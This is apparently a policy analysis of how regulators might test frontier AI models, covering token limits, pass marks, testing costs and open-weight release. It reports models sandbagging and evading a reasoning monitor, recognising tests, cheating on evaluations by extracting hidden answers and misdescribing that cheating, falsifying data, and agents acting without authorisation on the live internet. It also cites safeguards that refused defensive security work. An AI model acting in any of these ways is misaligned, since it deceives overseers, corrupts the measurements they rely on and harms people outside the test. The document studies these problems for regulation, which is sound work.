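Tests may understate what a model can do, partly because testers limit how many tokens it can use on each task. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the limit on a set of hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. At the lower limit, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. At the higher limit, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person about 14 hours. No model finished a 32-step attack on a simulated network until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

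The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI's estimate that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months came from tests at the lower limit. At the higher limit, the trend over the past year has been about 60% steeper. Extra tokens don't help on every test, though. Scores soon stopped rising on a test of medical answers, where a model can't easily check its own work. A reviewer can therefore raise the limit in steps to see whether the score levels off. If it is still rising when the money runs out, the final score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

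Refusals to answer can also lower a model's score. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, and OpenAI treats 80%, a level based on experts' answers, as a warning level. Astra scored 63% by ordinary marking, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct because the model might have known the answer. OpenAI used the higher, more cautious figure, but a law that left the choice to developers would allow the lower one.

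A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, and a monitoring program that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform on its own, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

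High scores can mislead too. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known browser flaws, but partly from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw it recalled.

### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only in the test. Researchers check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, said that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour either way, because Astra so often recognised the test.

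More realistic tests help, but an agent can find clues that its testers overlooked. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in an isolated computing environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its staff.

Models also make mistakes about whether they are in a test. Anthropic later explained that, in the accidents it disclosed in July, the testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. UK AISI also had an accident that month. AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers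 in UK cyber test*, the agent had reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably real, but apparently decided that the developers it met there were part of the exercise.

A regulator can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model classified the situation as artificial, since it might classify a real one the same way. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on to learn what a capable attacker could do with the model. A more artificial test would have endangered nobody outside, but the model could have detected it more easily and AISI would have learned less.

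### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

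| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a law required a full review of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would not need one under METR's usual rule but would under either of the others. Even under the usual rule the result is uncertain, because 24 hours is well inside the confidence interval. Each rule is defensible, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as set, but one that breaks into the scoring system has shown a skill that should worry a regulator.

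METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be right, but a regulator that blocked or approved a model on such grounds would be relying on expert opinion and the developer's data rather than on a measurement.

Other models have the same problem as Sol. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July, found that every model it checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Asking the models afterwards wasn't a reliable way to detect cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand to remove results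 that a model got by cheating. It warned that pressure to work quickly could make such checks difficult, and a 30-day legal deadline would add to that pressure.

### What no failures in 3,000 attempts can prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer, and the model never gives one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is:

*(1 − p)^3,000*

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 attempts is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For other test sizes, testers can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, as long as none failed.

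If people used the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day. The test can't rule out that many, although the true number could also be zero. To show with the same confidence that the model would fail less than once a day, testers would need about 30 million attempts without a failure.

The calculation assumes that ordinary uses resemble the test. If only one use in 10,000 were a request for dangerous help, there would be 1,000 such requests a day, and the same rate would allow one failure a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure, since one more fraudulent email matters much less than one more usable recipe for a pathogen.

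The bound on the failure rate holds only for attempts drawn at random from the same source as the test, so it does not cover people who search for weaknesses. Even 3,000 clean results with existing jailbreaks do not show that the model will resist new ones. An attacker can study each refusal and change the next request. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it and share it, and the model may fail on close to 100% of the requests that use it.

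Even for a model's own behaviour, with no attacker involved, the bound applies only to the situation tested. In 20,000 of Apollo's runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra never falsified data. That puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700 for that task with those instructions. Without the explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of the same task.

### Four possible pass marks

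Legislators can choose among several standards for release. The judgements below about current models rest on the test results published in 2025 and 2026.

| Pass mark | Could a current frontier model meet it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Not in computer security; possibly for other dangers | Testers cannot prove incapacity |
| Safeguards withstand a stated effort | Yes, if the law asks for a few hours of expert attack | Attack methods improve |
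| No significant added risk over available models | Often, unless the model is well ahead | The comparison keeps changing |
| Reasoned safety case | Yes, if the reviewer accepts the argument | Depends on the reviewer's judgement |

**No dangerous capability.** This is the simplest rule to state, and Astra would fail it because of its hacking ability. Astra might pass if the law defined danger more narrowly. For example, OpenAI found that Astra fell short of the level at which the company would worry about AI improving itself. The rule would also keep useful models off the market, since people who repair software need to find the same flaws as people who attack it. It would also require proof that a model lacks a capability, which is what tests provide least well.

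The law could require **safeguards that withstand a stated effort**, specifying who attacks the model, for how long, with what tools, and what counts as success. The time an attack takes depends greatly on what counts as success. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AISI specialists he leads needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for some other harmful content. Safeguards can improve quickly. Within six months, some models went from resisting for 10 minutes to resisting for seven hours.

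A requirement that safeguards block biological help for three hours would be realistic for the best-protected closed models, but nobody has shown that any model could resist a government's experts for a month. Open-weight models would have particular trouble passing because users can remove the safeguards. A pass would also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that finds ways past even the best-defended systems, so a model that had resisted human experts for hours might need another test.

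OpenAI's standard for its own release was less exact. Before launching Astra, OpenAI said its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from using the model to attack well-defended critical systems. Because the standard didn't state how much attacker effort the safeguards had to withstand, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model had met it.

A reviewer applying a **no significant added risk** rule would compare the new model with what people can already use. METR reasoned this way when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement", because it had already found that modest advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the respects it examined. The argument for the rule is that blocking a model achieves little if criminals have an equally good one.

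The comparison changes whenever anyone releases a model. AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on its short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. If a regulator had blocked Opus 4.6 for its hacking skill, the case for keeping it off the market would have largely disappeared within four months. The rule would restrict the first company to reach a new level of skill more than the companies that followed.

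Comparing each new model with those already released could let danger build up gradually. If each release added 10% to the risk and the regulator considered 10% insignificant, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6. The law could prevent this by comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date, but then models would eventually fail for abilities that everyone already had access to.

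AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The developer of a model with hacking skills might argue that its filters block most dangerous requests, that experts need several hours to get past them, and that it would detect anyone trying for that long and close their account before they did much harm. The reviewer would examine the evidence for each step and look for missing steps.

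This suits a model like Astra, which has a dangerous ability and several layers of protection. OpenAI wrote an internal report of this kind, and its leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. A mandate would give that decision to someone else. That reviewer might have accepted the evidence on safeguards but still questioned the monitoring, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

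Some of the evidence would be hard to get. METR warned that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may have learned to evade monitoring, and that checking this takes deep access to a developer's internal systems. A reviewer who sees only the finished model can't check it. Safety cases also give an official wide discretion, so two similar models could get different decisions.

### Perfection and stated risk

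No current frontier model could meet a rule that its safeguards be impossible to bypass. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, and the UK government said the same when it published AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI. However, the time AISI needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Testers could not certify that a model met such a rule anyway, since failing to find a bypass doesn't prove that none exists. If officials treated any bypass as a failure, including the one reported for Anthropic's Fable 5, they could keep every frontier model off the market without showing that it was worse than the others.

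Supporters of testing can reply that other industries don't demand perfection either. Aviation regulators accept that an airliner's systems may fail catastrophically if each such failure is extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Makers of safes face deliberate attackers, as AI developers do. An American safe rated TL-30 has resisted expert testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. Buyers understand that a burglar could still open it, so they add alarms and guards.

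The comparison with aircraft and safes supports setting a stated limit, but an AI regulator would find it harder to choose the number. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a failure from long records of how parts wear out, and nobody has such records for frontier models. A published jailbreak may also work for everyone who uses the model until the developer blocks it, whereas a burglar who defeats one safe gets only its contents. A pass mark for AI could therefore set both how long the safeguards must withstand experts' attempts to bypass them and how quickly the developer must fix any bypass found later.

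## What testing costs and which developers can bear it

A reviewer must spend more to find out whether a model meets a stricter pass mark. For the largest developers, a test would cost little compared with training, and waiting for the result would usually cost more than the test itself. The same test could ruin a small developer, although most current proposals would not cover one.

### The direct costs

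The cost of running the model is the easiest to measure. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) cost about $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. The tests involved 21,730 attempts, each costing less than $2. Harder tasks cost far more. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, so a reliable result takes several runs. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

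A safety test can use even more computation, because the reviewer wants to measure the most the model can do. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 and a reviewer makes ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks. The tests would cost at most $12,500 at UK AISI's lower limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to $250,000 at its higher limit of 50 million.

Falling prices for running AI models do not necessarily make testing them much cheaper. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reported that running a model at a given level of performance becomes between 9 and 900 times cheaper each year. But a reviewer has to test the newest models, often by letting them reason at length, and Cottier thought that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a set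 of programming tasks, had stayed roughly constant, though for some models it had risen to thousands of dollars.

Researchers can cut some question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for tests of agents the reduction is at most about 3.5-fold. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts partway through an attempt whether the agent will succeed, so that testers can stop early. These methods suit rankings better than safety tests. Thirty attempts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, while 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. Testers who stop early could also miss a dangerous ability, since no model finished AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

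Specialist staff can cost as much as the computation. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per person per year, ten people working for 30 days cost about $290,000. CAISI completed about 40 assessments between August 2024 and May 2026, or roughly 23 a year. At that rate, its 2026 funding of $15 million works out at about $650,000 per assessment, but this overstates the cost of testing because the money also pays for CAISI's work on standards.

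An audit of a whole company can cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, gives rough estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for a light audit and several million dollars a year for a demanding one. According to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), a 2021 audit of the drug company AstraZeneca's use of AI took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, even though it included no technical tests.

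### Access, paperwork and repairs

Reviewers can save money by accepting less access to the model, but they may then miss what they were looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the Institute for Progress's rate, their time was worth only about $25,000, but they could investigate just seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

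Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's inner workings it could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The models in both experiments were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they suggest that limiting access for some tests could save money but would make a dishonest developer harder to catch.

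The most detailed estimate of developers' own costs is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules. It priced the strictest draft of the Act then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it estimated about €640,000 for extra internal tests, €410,000 for external tests, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million was 0.07% of the estimated investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the investment was 97% smaller, but the total cost was still about €800,000, or 1.34% of the investment.

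The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment, although a developer can reuse them for its next model. If the developer rented the chips for about $140 million, compliance would cost about 1% of that amount, which is still small but more than ten times the group's figure.

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* reports that the European Commission expected certification under the AI Act to cost €16,800 to €23,000 per system, or 10% to 14% of the development cost. Those figures imply a system that cost about €165,000 to build, so the estimate is of little use for frontier models, which cost far more to build. Official figures for the American state audit laws are harder to find.

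Repairs are the least predictable expense, because nobody knows in advance what the test will find. Each repair also calls for another test. If every version has the same chance *f* of failing, the average number of tests before one passes is:

*1 ÷ (1 − f)*

A developer would need two tests on average to pass if the chance of failing each one were even, and three if it were two in three. The Future Society's estimate allows for one failed external test but includes no retraining.

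| Item | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 | Measured |
| Long hacking tests, 1,000 attempts | Up to $250,000 | Illustration with an assumed token price |
| Ten reviewers for 30 days | $290,000 | Derived from the Institute for Progress's estimate |
| One CAISI assessment | $650,000 | Derived from its budget, includes other work |
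| Outside audit of a developer | $300,000 to several million dollars a year | Loose estimate by supporters of auditing |
| Internal tests and documentation, 10^26 FLOP model | €1 million | Estimate by an advocacy group |
| EU certification of a small AI system | €16,800 to €23,000 | Official estimate |

For a very large model, the reviewers, the long hacking tests, and the developer's internal tests and documentation would together cost about $1.7 million, at $1.15 to the euro. Secure computing and a second round of tests could bring the total close to $3 million.

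Industry groups sometimes cite much larger sums. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it provides almost no information about the cost of testing a frontier model.

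### What a delay costs

Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading model on its capability index, which combines the results of many tests, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day wait before release would take up about 61% of that time, and a 60-day wait would be longer than seven weeks.

These percentages exaggerate the loss if every competitor has to wait. When a law delays the leader and its closest rival by the same 30 days, the leader keeps its seven-week lead, which starts a month later. If the rival is exempt, or is based abroad and can release without waiting, the 30-day wait would cut the lead to 19 days. A queue for review can have the same effect within one country, because a developer whose review starts late may lose its lead to one whose review started on time.

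The loss also depends on what the company sells in the meantime. A simple estimate is:

*cost of delay = days ÷ 365 × (annual revenue with the new model − annual revenue without it)*

If a new model would raise a large developer's annual revenue from $2 billion to $2.6 billion, a 30-day wait would cost about $49 million in revenue, or 16 times as much as a $3 million test. The extra delay could be much shorter if the review ran alongside tests the company would have done anyway. Sales might also be postponed rather than lost, as when a customer signs the same contract a month later.

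A start-up with nothing else to sell has no revenue while it waits to release its model. If it spends $10 million a year, a 30-day wait uses about $820,000. That is less than the test itself costs, but a company with six months of money left would lose a sixth of the time it has to find customers or investors.

### When the test is too expensive

A $3 million test would take 0.3% of a $1 billion annual research budget and 30% of a $10 million one. If each company released four models a year, testing would take 1.2% of the larger budget and exceed the smaller one. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a fixed cost favors large companies even when the same rules apply to every company.

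A law with a high compute threshold would rarely put a company in the second position. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, so a $3 million test would add about 2%. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, training costs about $14 million, and the same test would add 21%. A developer with only $10 million to spend could not afford either training run, so it would have to pay for the test only if the law had a lower threshold, covered cheap modifications, or defined models by their dangerous abilities.

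That makes the lower threshold hard to justify without a short screening test. With one, a small developer would pay for the $3 million review only if its model seemed dangerous. The developer might still be unable to afford the review, but the public would have a stronger reason to insist on it.

### What a data protection law did to apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives some idea of how a costly rule affects small developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. It concluded that the law made about a third of existing apps disappear and reduced the launch of new ones by 47.2%.

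The fall in launches may matter more. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns, so a new cost mainly removes apps that few people use, but the developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. If nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, a rule that halves the number of launches will also halve the number of later hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated that the value consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%. This figure leaves out any benefit from better privacy that consumers overlook when they choose an app.

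A survey of 650 German developers supports part of the explanation. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's own removal of outdated and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the Play Store in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. There was no comparable drop in Apple's store, whose developers also had to comply with the law.

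This makes the claim about existing apps doubtful. The fall in launches is harder to attribute to Google, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. But they had no comparison group of apps clearly unaffected by the law, since it applied to companies anywhere that handled Europeans' data. Launches also began to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or something else may have discouraged them.

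The study is a better guide to a broad AI testing law than to a narrow one, because the GDPR applied to hobbyists and giant companies alike and the app stores held millions of products. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover a few dozen releases a year, by companies that can spend more than $100 million on training. If a broad law discouraged many small developers, the public could lose some models that would have become important, without anyone knowing which ones.

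### Too few assessors

A company that can afford a test may still be unable to get one if there are too few assessors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage would stop new bridges as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market for assessors every year. The study would cover the market's capacity and barriers to entry, so it would reveal a shortage but would not end it.

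Large developers are already arranging their own supply of evaluators. Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). If companies like Anthropic reserve most of the qualified evaluators, a newcomer may have to wait or pay more.

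Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification, expects competition among licensed evaluators to improve their methods. It praised the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke the licences of unreliable evaluators. But strict licensing could leave too few evaluators for competition to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers to take part in audits. It also recommends limited legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, because a small firm that fears a lawsuit from a large developer may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Such protection could increase the number of auditors, but if it were too broad, it would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

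A test can also help a newcomer. A hospital or bank may hesitate to buy a model from a company it has never heard of, and a respected outside assessment would give the buyer some assurance. The benefit depends on whether customers trust the test and whether the newcomer can afford it.

### Crossing the line or building on someone else's model

Size thresholds protect small developers until they grow, but the sudden cost of crossing one could persuade a company to train a slightly smaller model or delay a sale. This is unlikely to be a serious problem under the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, since a company with $5 billion in revenue can easily pay for an audit that costs several million dollars a year. But if the threshold were $10 million in revenue, a single $3 million test would cost a company that had just crossed it about 30% of its revenue. Legislators could soften the change by giving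 companies a year's notice after they cross the threshold, or by charging fees that rise gradually with size.

Many start-ups build products on a large model that they access through its developer's servers, rather than training their own. If the law required testing only of the original model, these start-ups would not pay for the tests directly. They would still have to wait for a new version to be tested, and their products might stop working if the government withdrew the model. Any fee that the developer passed on would be small, because it would be spread over all its customers.

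A start-up that trains a covered model further may become responsible for testing the result. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers a rule for anyone whose further training uses more than 15% of the original computation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, reaching that threshold would cost about $15 million, which probably only a large organisation could afford. Like the European Commission's threshold of one third, the rule would exempt most small firms, but it would also fail to cover developers who cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

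Kalkar and colleagues argue that the need for independent verification depends on how a company uses a model, because the same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another. They would require verification only for sufficiently risky uses, and a new version of the model would need another review. This could catch harms that a test of the original model would miss. It would also cover many more small firms, for which even the Commission's €16,800 could be a noticeable share of a product's budget. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a wide mandate.

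Small companies want different things from regulation. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, argued in 2023 that regulating the dominant AI models would encourage innovation by small firms, according to a statement cited by The Future Society. A company that builds on a large model may gain if the developer has to find the model's faults first, while a company trying to train a competing model has more reason to worry about the cost.

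### Who should pay

If developers pay for their own tests, the companies that create the work bear the cost and have a reason not to submit every minor update. But the fee is hardest on the smallest companies.

An industry levy can spread the cost of testing according to developers' size. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund and not choose their own evaluators, an arrangement partly modelled on the fees that drug companies pay for government reviews. Suppose 40 reviews a year cost $3 million each, or $120 million in total, and are funded by five large developers that each spend $20 billion a year on AI and ten small ones that each spend $50 million. If every developer paid the same share of its spending, a small one would pay about $60,000 a year and a large one about $24 million.

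The five large companies would then provide more than 99% of the money and might expect a say in how the reviewer spends it. A law could fix the levy for several years so that they could not threaten to withhold it. The law would also need to limit the number of free reviews, since a developer that had already paid the levy would have no financial reason to submit fewer models.

Taxpayers could pay instead. The $120 million would be a tiny share of the federal budget but eight times CAISI's funding for 2026, and Congress could cut it in any year. Hatheway suggested combining public money with donations to support independent research institutes. She also pointed out that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives computing credits from the developers it works with. Public money could replace those credits.

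Some kinds of help would cost a government less than paying for every test. It could waive the fee for a small company's first model, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for a small company's first drug application. The EU already lets small companies supply simpler technical documentation, and the European Commission says the revision of the AI Act extends some of this relief to somewhat larger companies.

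Free public test suites would help small developers find problems before the official review. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends that evaluators publish their detailed results in a common format, because companies, academics and auditors now pay to run many of the same tests. But a developer could train its model on public questions, and detailed results from a test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so the official reviewer would need to keep some tests secret and pay for them itself.

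Shared public computing would let a small developer run the longer tests without buying its own chips, but neither free computing nor a fee waiver would shorten the wait. A company with one product and enough money for six months could benefit more from an early place in the queue, which would delay the large developers behind it by a few days.

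## Models whose weights are published

A reviewer who tests a closed model is testing much the same product that customers will use. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can alter the model the same day, so the reviewer also has to find out what they could turn it into. That takes more work, and it may lead the reviewer to reject an open-weight model even though a closed model with the same abilities would pass.

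### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard for every user at once, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but anyone who benefits from the fault will keep the old one.

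CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could detect this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees, and it banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

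Safeguards are also easier to remove. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so someone who has the weights can leave it out. Refusals come from the model's training, and a little further training can undo them. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

Open weights also have advantages. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

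### Testing altered versions

The French developer Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Mistral measured a refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious requests about cyberattacks, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The measurement covers the version Mistral released, so it gives little information about a copy that someone has trained to stop refusing.

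No reviewer can test every possible alteration, but a law could specify how much money, time, expertise and specialised text an attacker is assumed to have. The reviewer's team would try to bring out the model's dangerous abilities within those limits, then repeat the capability tests on the most dangerous version it made. That version's score would count towards whether the model passes. The team would need strict security because it would be making a more dangerous model than the one the developer submitted.

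In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models with 6.9 billion parameters each. For some of them, they first removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two suspect terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

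The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack was cheap, however. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it took 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that is nine hours on one chip, or $17. Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters for each token, so the same attack on it would cost about $130. For $10,000, an attacker could train it on 23 billion tokens, 77 times as many as in the experiment, although they might not find that much relevant text. The experiment therefore gives no assurance about what a well-funded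 group could do. A model could pass a test that assumes a hobbyist with $1,000 but fail one that assumes an organisation with $1 million, so legislators would have to decide which attacker they were worried about.

The budget also has to allow for information from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material when someone included it in the request or connected the model to a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the material. A test that allowed only further training would make filtering look better than it is. However, someone who already has the right documents needs the model less.

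### Whether one standard would ban open release

Opponents of a uniform test can argue that it would in effect prohibit open weights at the frontier, even if the law never mentioned them. The argument is that the most capable closed models have dangerous abilities and would pass only because of their safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so an equally capable one would fail, and its developer could release it lawfully only by keeping the weights private.

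Whether a model needs safeguards to pass depends on the pass mark, because a model can also pass by lacking the dangerous ability. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never ran code of its own choice on the target, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. With their safeguards switched off, the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. They scored 76.2% overall, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

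Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If the legal threshold were running code of the attacker's choice, Kimi K3 would pass this test without any working safeguards, while the closed models would need theirs to pass. But open-weight models would pass only as long as they are weaker, and the first one to reach the threshold would fail.

Anyone can remove an open model's refusals, but it is less certain that anyone can supply knowledge the model lacks. The filtering experiment suggests that a developer could publish a model that knows little about dangerous biology and would still know little after a modest attempt to teach it. It is unclear whether this would work for a frontier model, because the models in the experiment were much smaller and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

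Filtering looks less promising for computer security. Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* in November 2026 that a Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber-related data from the model's training. One likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing good software, and no developer wants to remove that knowledge.

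The argument also assumes that a dangerous ability counts against a model even if attackers can already get it elsewhere. Under a rule that forbids only significant added risk, it might not count. Suppose the reviewer spends $10,000 altering a new open-weight model, and the altered model completes 34% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the best open-weight model already available completes 32% after the same changes, blocking the new one would barely hinder an attacker. If the older model completes only 10%, the case for blocking is much stronger.

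The reviewer should compare altered versions of both models. Otherwise, a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. A closed model with the same ability should count as available only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards.

Blocking a model's release also keeps it from people defending against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports a similar claim by Mistral, that its Large 4 model solved 93% of a set of security exercises on which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the task. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not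 Anthropic, signed a July letter that used this argument to urge governments not to prohibit open weights.

A uniform standard would ban the open release of highly capable models if it required safeguards that still work after the model is altered and took no account of what was already available. If it instead measured how much risk a model added to what was already available, it would mostly restrict developers whose open-weight models were well ahead of all the others. Developers have the best chance of meeting even the stricter standard in biology, by filtering the training data.

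### Who answers for a modified model

Thousands of people may adapt a popular open-weight model, and no reviewer could test every version. Legislators can hold the original developer responsible for what others do with the model, or require anyone who changes it substantially to apply for a new test.

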